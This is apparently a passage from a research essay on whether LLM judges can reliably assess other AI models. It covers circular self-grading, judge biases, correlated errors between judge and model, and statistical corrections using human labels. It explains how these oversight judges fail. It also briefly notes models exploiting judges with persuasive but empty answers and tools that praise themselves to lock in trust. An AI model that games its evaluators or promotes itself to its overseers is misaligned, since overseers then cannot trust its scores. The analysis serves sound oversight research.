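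*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that this position has greater drawbacks than Alston thought. He later admitted a large drawback himself, that believers in crystal balls can use the same defence. If a crystal ball is reliable, they can use its record to show that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his remark that this is "to offer a stone instead of bread", since people ask about reliability in order to tell good sources from bad ones. An Overseer asks for the same reason, so Alston's defence doesn't help the developer.

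### A test that could not have come out badly

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of a car's fuel gauge makes the fault easier to see. Titelbaum goes through it step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's gauge works, but she has never checked it. One day she sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right that time. She does the same on many other days and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. All of Roxanne's steps satisfy that theory, yet she has never compared the gauge with anything else. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, and most agree that it gives her no reason to trust the gauge. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, oppose a blanket ban on such reasoning, but they restrict it too.

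Titelbaum argues that Roxanne's investigation is flawed by design. If she understands her procedure, she knows from the start that nothing she sees will count against the gauge. He calls this a no-lose investigation and argues that, apart from a few odd cases, such investigations can't justify anything. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and convincing false ones if he hasn't. The king will hear about conquests either way, so he learns nothing. Cohen makes a similar point about someone who tests his colour vision by looking at cards and inferring each card's colour from how it looks, since that person knows how the test will come out before he sees a card.

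Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Suppose the developer's model is right either 95% or 60% of the time, and it gets ten out of ten when he marks its answers against a key. The probability of that score is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the model is 95% accurate and about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) if it is 60% accurate, so the result favours the higher accuracy by about 99 to 1. If the model instead marks itself and always approves its own answers, a perfect score is certain at either accuracy, so it favours neither hypothesis, however many questions the model answers.

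Real models do sometimes find errors in their own answers when they reread them, such as a dropped minus sign. But suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, five because of slips like that and 15 because it learned something false. If it catches all the slips and none of the other errors, it will report a score of 95. A model with the same five slips and no false information would also report 95. Self-grading is useful for finding slips, but a developer can't use it to distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time.

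### A second model of the same kind

An Overseer who asks one untested model to grade another has no more reason to trust the result than if the model had graded itself, however different the two models are. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, doubts that self-reference is what makes circular reasoning bad. His example is Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" and believes him when he says yes. On Barnett's view, Raymond's mistake is to trust a source he has no prior reason to think reliable, which would be a mistake on any other subject too. Asking a second islander about the first would be no better if the second could just as easily be a knave.

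Titelbaum's diagnosis is more favourable to the second model, because that model might mark some of the first model's answers wrong. But the result also has to depend on whether the answers are right. A judge that tossed a coin could fail a good model, but its verdicts would be worthless.

The fault therefore carries over to the extent that the second model would approve the first one's mistakes. It carries over almost completely when the second model is a copy of the first, since their answers might differ only by chance. It also carries over for any false claim that both models learned from the same web pages. The second model can still catch mistakes that only the first one makes.

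Anthropic's two audits of Claude Mythos Preview, one judged by an older Claude model and one by Mythos Preview itself, are an intermediate case. If Mythos Preview had rated itself much more favourably than the older model did, the comparison would probably have exposed it, so the absence of any sign of self-favouring is some evidence against such bias. But if all Claude models are lenient about some kind of misbehaviour, both sets of scores would be too favourable and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

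### Is LLM judging circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, that using one LLM to judge another is "circular by construction" in most of today's agent software, however good the models are. In such software, an agent calls tools and stores what they return. One tool might look up a database record, while another passes a question to a second LLM. If the second LLM answers "High risk", the software stores this opinion as an observation, just like the database record. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term semantic laundering for this process, in which a poorly supported claim gains the standing of a well-supported one only because it passed through a trusted channel.

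They make three assumptions about the software:

1. It treats the agent's statements and the tools' results as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool's result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It assigns each claim a status, such as whether the agent may assert it outright, and statements by LLMs can influence that status.

Suppose the agent makes a claim, the second LLM comments on it, and the software treats that comment as an observation when deciding the claim's status. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that the same process that produced the claim then helps to certify it. They say a better model wouldn't solve the problem, because even an ideal LLM produces statements rather than observations.

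The conclusion doesn't follow, because the assumptions make the comment the same type of thing as the claim but don't give it the same source. Two witnesses to a car crash also produce the same type of thing, and one can confirm the other's account without circularity. It also matters what evidence the second LLM has. In Romanchuk and Bondar's example of one agent validating another, the validator receives only the first agent's claim, so it adds no evidence, whereas a judge that runs the code a model claims to have tested makes a new observation. Under their own definition, new observations can strengthen a claim.

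A broader objection is that human judgement would fail the same test. People also interpret what they see, and Alston and Zagzebski both point out that nobody can certify human faculties from outside. If every interpreter needs outside certification before it can support a claim, human reviewers can't support one either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if people can learn from a source only after they know it is reliable, they need another source to establish its reliability, and so on. Since they don't have infinitely many sources, they end up reasoning in a circle and know nothing.

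This objection defeats the general claim, but it doesn't excuse an Overseer who never checks her judge. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source. The senses are probably basic, so people have to trust them. An LLM judge isn't basic, because people can read some of the same transcripts, just as Roxanne could check her tank with a dipstick. On tasks that no person can check, though, a judge would come close to being basic, and an Overseer might be unable to avoid circular reasoning when she argues that it is reliable.

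Romanchuk and Bondar's remedy is sensible even though their theorem isn't convincing. They want software to distinguish between tools that observe the world, tools that compute results from observations by fixed rules, and tools that generate statements. The software would also keep generated statements out of the record of observations. Anyone investigating a bad decision could then see whether it was based on an LLM's opinion. But they would always count such an opinion as weak, which goes too far. An LLM judge that has given the correct verdict on thousands of similar cases deserves more weight than one nobody has tested.

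### What disagreement proves without an answer key

An Overseer can learn something about the graders' accuracy from their verdicts even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose two graders each mark the same ten answers right or wrong, and they disagree on four. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those four, so they made at least four errors between them, and at least one of them made two or more. If the Overseer needs both to be at least 90% accurate, she knows that at least one falls short, though not which.

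If both graders agree on all ten answers, their agreement alone doesn't show whether they are right, because they could both be right every time or wrong every time. Agreement can be good evidence, as it was with the ten reviewers who worked alone, but only if the Overseer has some reason to think the graders are usually right and don't make the same mistakes.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns this reasoning into what he calls a no-knowledge alarm. When there are more than two possible grades, his method goes through every possible combination of grade counts in the unknown answer key and checks whether all the graders could meet a required standard. If no combination allows this, at least one grader must fall short, but the alarm can't identify which. If a proposed answer key conflicts with the graders, logic can't show whether the key or the graders are wrong.

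Corrada-Emmanuel's worked example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark. GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators each graded every pair as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. He says the grades prove that at least one grader was less than 50% accurate on some type of pair, but the counts he gives don't prove this. If the creators' grades were all correct, GPT-4 would have been right on three of the four wins for A, 10 of the 18 wins for B and all three ties, which is more than half in each case.

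Because the two graders disagreed on nine of the 25 pairs, at least one of them made five or more errors and was right on at most 20 pairs, or 80%. Measured against the majority view of human experts, GPT-4 was right on 14 pairs and the authors on 15. Disagreement limits how accurate the graders can be, but their real accuracy may be far below that limit.

### SAGE and the consistency of judges

A single judge can also disagree with itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE that looks for such contradictions without using human labels. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares six answers two at a time, which makes 15 pairs. It sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and either picks the better answer or calls a tie. SAGE gives the judge two scores:

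- *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict.
- *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has at least one violation.

The full test takes 19,500 verdicts, which cost less than $7 with a cheap model. In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from one model, so the differences were smaller. Feng and colleagues tested 13 LLMs, all from 2025 or earlier, and also had 20 graduate students judge a sample of 50 questions. The table gives the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts:

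| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures measure how often people disagree with each other. They don't show how often one person contradicts herself, so they can't establish that the best LLM is more consistent than a person.

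If a question has a correct answer, a judge that gives conflicting verdicts on a pair is wrong at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore got at least 12.5% of its verdicts wrong in the hard version. The other score adds less than it seems to, because every conflicting pair already requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these pairs account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08 changes needed per hard question. Contradictions across several pairs, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, can explain at most the remaining 0.33.

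Feng and colleagues think judges apply different criteria to different pairs. When they had a judge write its criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair, instability fell by 16.1%. Panels of different LLMs were slightly more consistent than their best member. Debates between several agents based on the same LLM usually made judgments less consistent. With Qwen3-4B, a debate raised instability in the easy version from 12.9% to 33.4%.

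A consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures, and so would one that ranked every set of answers in the reverse of the correct order. Feng and colleagues nevertheless argue that SAGE is a good proxy for accuracy, because across the 13 LLMs, the more consistent judges also made fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with correlations of about 0.79 to 0.89. SAGE is therefore a useful, inexpensive first check on ordinary judges. But it took known answers to show that SAGE tracks accuracy, and the correlation might disappear if developers started training judges to be consistent.

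### Ways out of the circle

To escape this circularity, an overseer needs ground truth that doesn't come from models that share the judge's mistakes. Researchers can use human labels to estimate and correct the judge's errors. The main drawback is cost, and Forethought, a research organisation, expects human judgement to become disproportionately expensive as AI systems take over more of the other work in research and development. AI tools that help people find out what is true, the subject of Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, have the same difficulty as LLM judges.

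Developers can also plant faults, as AuditBench does, and see whether the judge finds them. But the test covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

Anyone can check the answers to some tasks, such as whether a program runs or a forecast comes true. Forethought suggests training LLMs only on text from before a certain date and then asking them about later events. A similar test could have an AI judge grade forecasts about those events. However, doing well on it wouldn't show that the judge can tell whether a model meant to deceive someone.

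A few cases with known answers can't show that a long chain of judges is reliable, because errors can build up along it. Suppose the first judge matches people's verdicts on 95% of yes/no questions, and each later judge matches the one before it on 95%. If the mismatches are unrelated, the fifth judge will match people on only about 80%, although every comparison showed 95% agreement. Forethought asks how to make errors in early AI systems shrink instead of compounding, and says it has no clear picture of the solution. Testing each new judge on fresh cases that people have labelled, instead of on its predecessor's verdicts, would at least reveal the decline.

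An Overseer also has to be willing to replace a judge that does badly. Forethought worries about what it calls trust lock-in, in which people come to trust tools that don't deserve it and that keep recommending themselves. Somebody could cause this deliberately by building a tool that looks neutral but serves their own agenda. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive early and become popular, and that its maker will have commercial reasons to let it praise itself and criticise its rivals.

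The same thing could happen if an Overseer asks her current judge to choose its successor. A judge that rates other models by how much they agree with it will recommend one that shares its mistakes, and the new judge will then approve the old one's verdicts. Forethought recommends making such tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones to trust. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate tools instead of building them. More simply, the Overseer can test both judges herself on the same labelled cases, chosen without help from either.

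## How AI assessors err and why shared errors matter

AI assessors make mistakes for two main reasons. An LLM judge can respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to its quality, such as length. It can also make the same errors as the model it is assessing, and so mark that model's wrong answers as correct. Researchers have known about the first problem since the early days of LLM judging and can partly correct for it. Shared errors are harder to deal with because a judge that misses half of a model's errors can still give the model exactly the right score.

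### GPT-4 and the first known biases

The standard practice of using LLMs as judges goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who named it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, on subjects from travel writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. Several LLMs and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of votes, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

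When GPT-4 and people compared two chatbots, they agreed about 70% of the time if the chatbots were nearly equal and close to 100% of the time if one was much better. AI judges and people are therefore least likely to agree when an Overseer wants to know whether a new model is slightly better or worse than the last one.

The same study measured several biases, including position bias. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and judges saw the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. When their verdicts changed with the order, all three mostly favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, since even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

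To test whether AI judges favour longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. Zheng and colleagues couldn't establish whether the judges also favoured their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Later studies found that models do rate their own outputs more highly.

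GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to simple maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. With the ordinary instructions, it marked an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to six, though it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then provided that solution as a reference, it failed in three.

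### Biases in newer judges

Newer models still have these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for 12 biases, including length and position, and finds severe biases in most of the judges. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. Two years of rapid progress after GPT-4 therefore did not remove the problem. The results don't show how biased today's best judges are, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much older than the models Anthropic now uses for its audits.

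Some verdicts are also close to random. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a judge repeatedly on the same pairs of answers. On 43% of pairs, the judge chose a given answer between 20% and 80% of the time. Recording only one verdict per pair hides this inconsistency. Repeating the question averages out the randomness but leaves the bias. In a test with a Llama model as judge and a budget of 120 comparisons, the ordinary method found 50% of the items that belonged at the top of a ranking. Choosing more informative comparisons raised this only to 51%, because they made a wrong ranking more precise. Correcting for the judge's bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

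A model can exploit a judge's weaknesses. Yu describes research in which a GPT-4 judge ranked a response with no real content highly because its style was persuasive. Such errors matter more now that developers use verdicts for more than ranking models. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that verdicts also serve as rewards in training and as filters for training data written by other models. If a judge favours padded answers, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to pad too.

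Other errors disappear when the judge has more information. Yu reports a study of 55 software development tasks in which an LLM judge that saw only the final output disagreed with the majority of human raters 31% of the time in one comparison, while an AI agent that could inspect the intermediate steps disagreed 0.3% of the time. This result is unusually good, and it comes from tasks where an agent can check for itself whether the code compiles and meets each requirement.

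### Whether agreement with people shows that a judge is valid

Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, call this convergent validity, meaning that a new measure gains credibility by matching an accepted one. They object that the accepted measure may itself be poor. Their example is SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that many researchers use to test judges. Its raters looked at five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities. One was fluency, which the instructions defined as whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical.

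Later studies compared these ratings with scores from judges given different tasks. Some judges scored one summary at a time, on a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, while others picked the more fluent of two. One study gave its judge a new definition of fluency, and another gave none. If the two sets of scores still correlate, the reason may be something other than fluency. Judges tend to confuse one quality with another, so a summary could get a high fluency score because it is relevant.

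Some "human" labels also come largely from machines. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges that grade code, reports that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 test cases. A model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. All the judges came from a single family of models. A judge's agreement with such labels is partly agreement with another model rather than with human experts.

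These criticisms are strongest for vague qualities such as helpfulness, where people may disagree about what they are rating, and much weaker when anyone can run the code or look up the answer. But a percentage of agreement can mislead even if every label is correct. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, without reading them. The judge will agree with the correct labels 90.5% of the time and give the model the correct average score.

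*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. Balanced agreement is a better measure. It is the average of the share of right answers the judge passes and the share of wrong answers it flags. The random judge passes 95% of right answers and flags 5% of wrong ones, so it scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

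### CAPA and judges that favour similar models

A judge and a model that are equally accurate may make entirely different mistakes or exactly the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to tell these cases apart:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

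Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. To calculate it, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities the two models give each option, add up the products, and average the totals over all the questions. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies as this pair would reach if their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues subtract it from observed agreement because accurate models often agree by both being right.

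For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they will choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%. They would therefore be expected to agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.28. A score of 1 means that they always agree, 0 means that they agree as often as unrelated models would, and a negative score means that they agree less often than that.

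Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. They used nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers supplied the CAPA scores and each model's true accuracy. The judges marked the answers in the models' own words right or wrong without an answer key.

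All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this preference could be deserved, since a good model is more likely to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored the smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, answering 51% of questions correctly compared with 41%.

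Public leaderboards often leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid favouritism. These results suggest that this isn't enough, because a judge can also favour another company's model that makes similar mistakes. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, and nobody has a good way to do so.

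Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, AI assessors will become more likely to make the same mistakes as the models they assess, while developers rely on them more because those mistakes are harder for people to find.

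### Judges that overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, the models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

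Random choice is a low standard, though, because good exam questions have tempting wrong answers, and two strangers would also tend to choose the same ones. So the high rates don't show that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. But the cause matters less to an Overseer than the fact that a judge will often accept a model's wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by treating one model's answers as the answer key and marking the other models against it. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. The size of the error follows from a simple sum:

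judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer − share on which only the model is right.

A strong model is often right where the judge is wrong, and the judge marks it down each time. This would happen even if their mistakes were unrelated. But when a judge overrates weaker models, it is a sign of shared mistakes, because on questions with four options, a judge whose errors were unrelated to the model's would underrate every model that did better than guessing.

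Kim's judges checked whether an answer matched their own, but most LLM judges read the answer and decide whether it is right. This might make them more accurate than Kim's judges, if a good argument shows them that they were wrong, or less accurate, as happened with GPT-4 when a wrong solution misled it. The judges in Goel and colleagues' study read the answers and still favoured models that resembled them.

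### A model and a judge that are each right 80% of the time

A small example shows how much depends on shared errors. A model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right. A judge, which would also get 800 right, passes an answer if it matches its own and flags it otherwise. The table shows what happens if their errors are unrelated, if the judge is wrong on half of the questions the model gets wrong, and if they make identical errors:

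| | Unrelated errors | Half of the model's errors shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (passed) | 640 | 700 | 800 |
| Both wrong (passed) | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Only the model right (flagged) | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the judge right (flagged) | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of the model's errors that the judge passes | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 80% | 80% |
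| CAPA | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |

A judge whose errors are unrelated to the model's seriously underrates the model but catches four-fifths of its mistakes. When half of the errors are shared, the judge's pass rate is exactly right, because the 100 wrong answers it passes cancel out the 100 right answers it flags, but it misses half of the model's mistakes. If those mistakes are dangerous actions, the second judge is worse despite its accurate score.

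The usual checks don't reveal the difference. The judge's verdicts are correct 80% of the time in all three cases, so its agreement with human labels is the same. An Overseer who compares only the overall pass rate with the one from human labels would choose the judge that shares half of the model's errors. If she then reread the answers that judge flagged, she would find that 100 of the 200 flags were false alarms and raise the pass rate to 90%, further from the truth than before. To find out what the judge misses, she has to read some of the answers it passed.

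### Panels of judges

Using several AI judges should help if their mistakes differ, but two studies from 2026 find that they often don't differ enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of questions about how two statements relate, such as whether one follows from the other. 100 people had labeled each question. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Giving some judges more weight couldn't fix this, because the missing information wasn't in any of their votes. People often disagree on such questions, so a panel may do better where the answers are clearer.

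*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. All ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Varying the model family, instructions or training run reduced shared errors a little but didn't eliminate them. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

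Adding more judges soon stops helping when their errors are correlated. A standard formula treats *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* as worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. If the ten unanimous reviewers who worked alone were worth only 3.5 independent ones, the evidence for safety would fall from about a million to 1 to very roughly 130 to 1.

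Researchers can make the same mistake when they report results. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, a statistical test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent observations may show a clear winner when a test based on only the 100 pairs would not.

Some developers instead give several copies of an LLM different roles and have them debate. Yu reports that one such system, ChatEval, agreed with people more closely than a single judge did, with correlations about 10% to 16% higher, and that the benefit shrank when all the copies had the same role. But in SAGE's tests, debate usually made judgments less consistent. A different role may lead a judge to look at a different part of an answer, but it doesn't give the judge knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

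### Correcting a judge with human labels

An Overseer can correct a judge's overall score without knowing which biases it has. Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 items as violations. People also read 400 of the items, chosen at random. They flag 12% of the 400, while the judge flags 9% of them. The judge's rate is three percentage points too low on the items people read, so the best guess is that it is three points too low overall:

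8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Its estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random samples, however bad the judge is. People's labels alone would give an estimate of 12%, which is also unbiased, but PPI can be more precise. Suppose people and the judge both flagged 30 of the 400 items, people alone flagged another 18, and the judge alone flagged another six. The margin of error is then about 2.4 percentage points with PPI and 3.2 without it. People would have to read nearly 700 items to get the same precision without a judge.

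The gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the correct ones. If they are only loosely related, basic PPI gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

Other methods start from the judge's two error rates. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and flags 90% of wrong ones. It will give a score of 86% to a model that is right 95% of the time, and 26% to one that is right 20% of the time. Its errors pull scores towards the middle, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the accuracy below which they raise scores and above which they lower them. To recover the true figure, a researcher subtracts the judge's pass rate for wrong answers (10%) from the score and divides by the gap between its pass rates for right and wrong answers,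 which for the first model gives (86 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 95%. The closer the judge is to guessing, the more human labels this correction needs.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same idea to a safety limit. Suppose an Overseer will accept violations in at most 5% of answers, and her judge catches 80% of violations but flags 4% of acceptable answers. If a model is exactly at her limit, the judge would flag 4% + (80% − 4%) × 5%, or 7.8%, of its answers. She should therefore compare the share of answers the judge flags with 7.8% rather than 5%, and allow for uncertainty in the two error rates.

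All these corrections need accurate labels and a sample that resembles the rest of the items, and they have to be redone for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, because a correction worked out on one model may not hold for the other. The findings on similarity explain why. A judge that shares model A's mistakes but not model B's will miss more of A's errors, so a single correction for both would favour A. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating every pairing of judge and model against ground truth.

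Correcting the overall score also doesn't correct individual verdicts. In the example with 10,000 items, the judge flagged only 800, but the Overseer learns that there are probably about 1,100 violations. She still doesn't know which unflagged items are violations. Many developers don't make even this correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation systems either treat a judge's verdicts as ground truth or adjust them by rules of thumb.

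### Why a judge can't do better than double the human labels

Developers would like a few human labels, combined with millions of cheap verdicts, to replace thousands of labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that this often can't work. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge either passes or flags it.
2. People label a random sample of the answers, and the judge's verdicts are available for these and for any number of others.
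3. The method of correction is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the answers.
4. The judge's verdicts are correct at least half of the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

Under these assumptions, AI verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels. If people have labelled 500 answers, no unbiased method can produce a more precise estimate than 1,000 human labels would give, however many AI verdicts it uses.

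The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general result in statistics, to show that no method does better than the refined version of PPI. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the variance of PPI's estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is (1 − *ρ*²) times what it would be with human labels alone. Each human label is therefore as informative as 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) labels used without the judge.

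To show that *ρ*² can't be more than one half, Dorner and colleagues fix the model's accuracy and the judge's, and vary the share of the model's wrong answers that the judge catches. *ρ*² is highest when the judge catches either none or all of them. If it catches none, *ρ*² is at most 1/9. If it catches all of them, *ρ*² is highest when the judge and the model are equally accurate. If both have accuracy *x*, *ρ*² is (2*x* − 1) / 2*x*, which approaches one half as *x* approaches 1.

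Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the judge gives 950 correct verdicts. In the best case, the judge flags all 50 wrong answers, and its own 50 mistakes are right answers that it also flags. Every answer it passes is then right, but a flagged answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Before the verdicts, the variance per answer was 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Afterwards, it is 0.25 for the tenth of the answers that were flagged and zero for the rest, which averages 0.025. More than half of the variance remains, so each label used with the verdicts gives as much precision as 1.9 labels without them.

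The theorem also covers the model and judge that are each right 80% of the time, but the gains are much smaller. If their errors are unrelated, 100 human labels combined with the judge's are as useful as at most 136 human labels alone. If the judge shares half of the model's errors, that figure falls to 116, and if the errors are identical, the judge adds nothing. The judge that shares half of the errors is less useful for correction than the one with unrelated errors, even though its raw score happened to be exactly right and the other's was 12 points too low.

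### Judging a model stronger than the judge

The fourth assumption describes a developer whose new model is better than any available judge. Without correction, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes/no questions, and three better models are right on all of those questions and some others, for totals of 85%, 90% and 100%. The judge passes only answers that match its own, so it scores the models at 95%, 90% and 80%. This reverses their true ranking, because the judge marks a model wrong whenever the model is right and the judge is not.

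Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but better models do tend to get most of the questions right that weaker ones get right. Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in MMLU, a popular benchmark. When Dorner and colleagues had it grade the ten leading models of July 2024, its ranking was very different from the true one. They also show that a judge that agrees with ground truth 95% of the time could score one model five points too high and another five points too low. Such a judge can reliably rank only models that are more than ten points apart, and the best models often differ by one or two.

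The limit can apply even when the judge is far more intelligent than the model. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in 99.9% of cases and the judge's verdicts are correct 99% of the time. The fourth assumption then holds. If the judge catches every violation, it will flag 11 cases in every 1,000, and only one of those flags will be correct. If humans label a random sample, adding the judge's verdicts makes each label as informative as only about 1.1 labels without them. The more safely a model behaves, the more accurate a judge has to be to save much human work in measuring the model's safety.

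In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gains were usually below the limit, even where the judge was better than the model and the theorem didn't apply. On MMLU, yes/no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, they slightly more than doubled the labels' value for Llama 3 70B, but less than doubled it for the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier researchers who applied PPI to LLM judges had rarely gained more than 50%.

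These are 2024 models, but a better judge changes the result only if it improves relative to the model it assesses. The limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Developers can sometimes build such a judge, either because checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when the judge can run a program that took a model hours to write, or because there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

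An Overseer can also drop the assumption of random sampling. She can divide the items into groups and apply the correction within each, in case the judge is better than the model on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this on the 57 subjects in MMLU. The gain was more than twofold on six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, but on only one when Llama 3.1 405B judged it. An Overseer who wants to find violations, not just count them, can also have people read more of the flagged items, as long as they read enough of the others to learn what the judge misses.

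## What relying on AI assessments does to people

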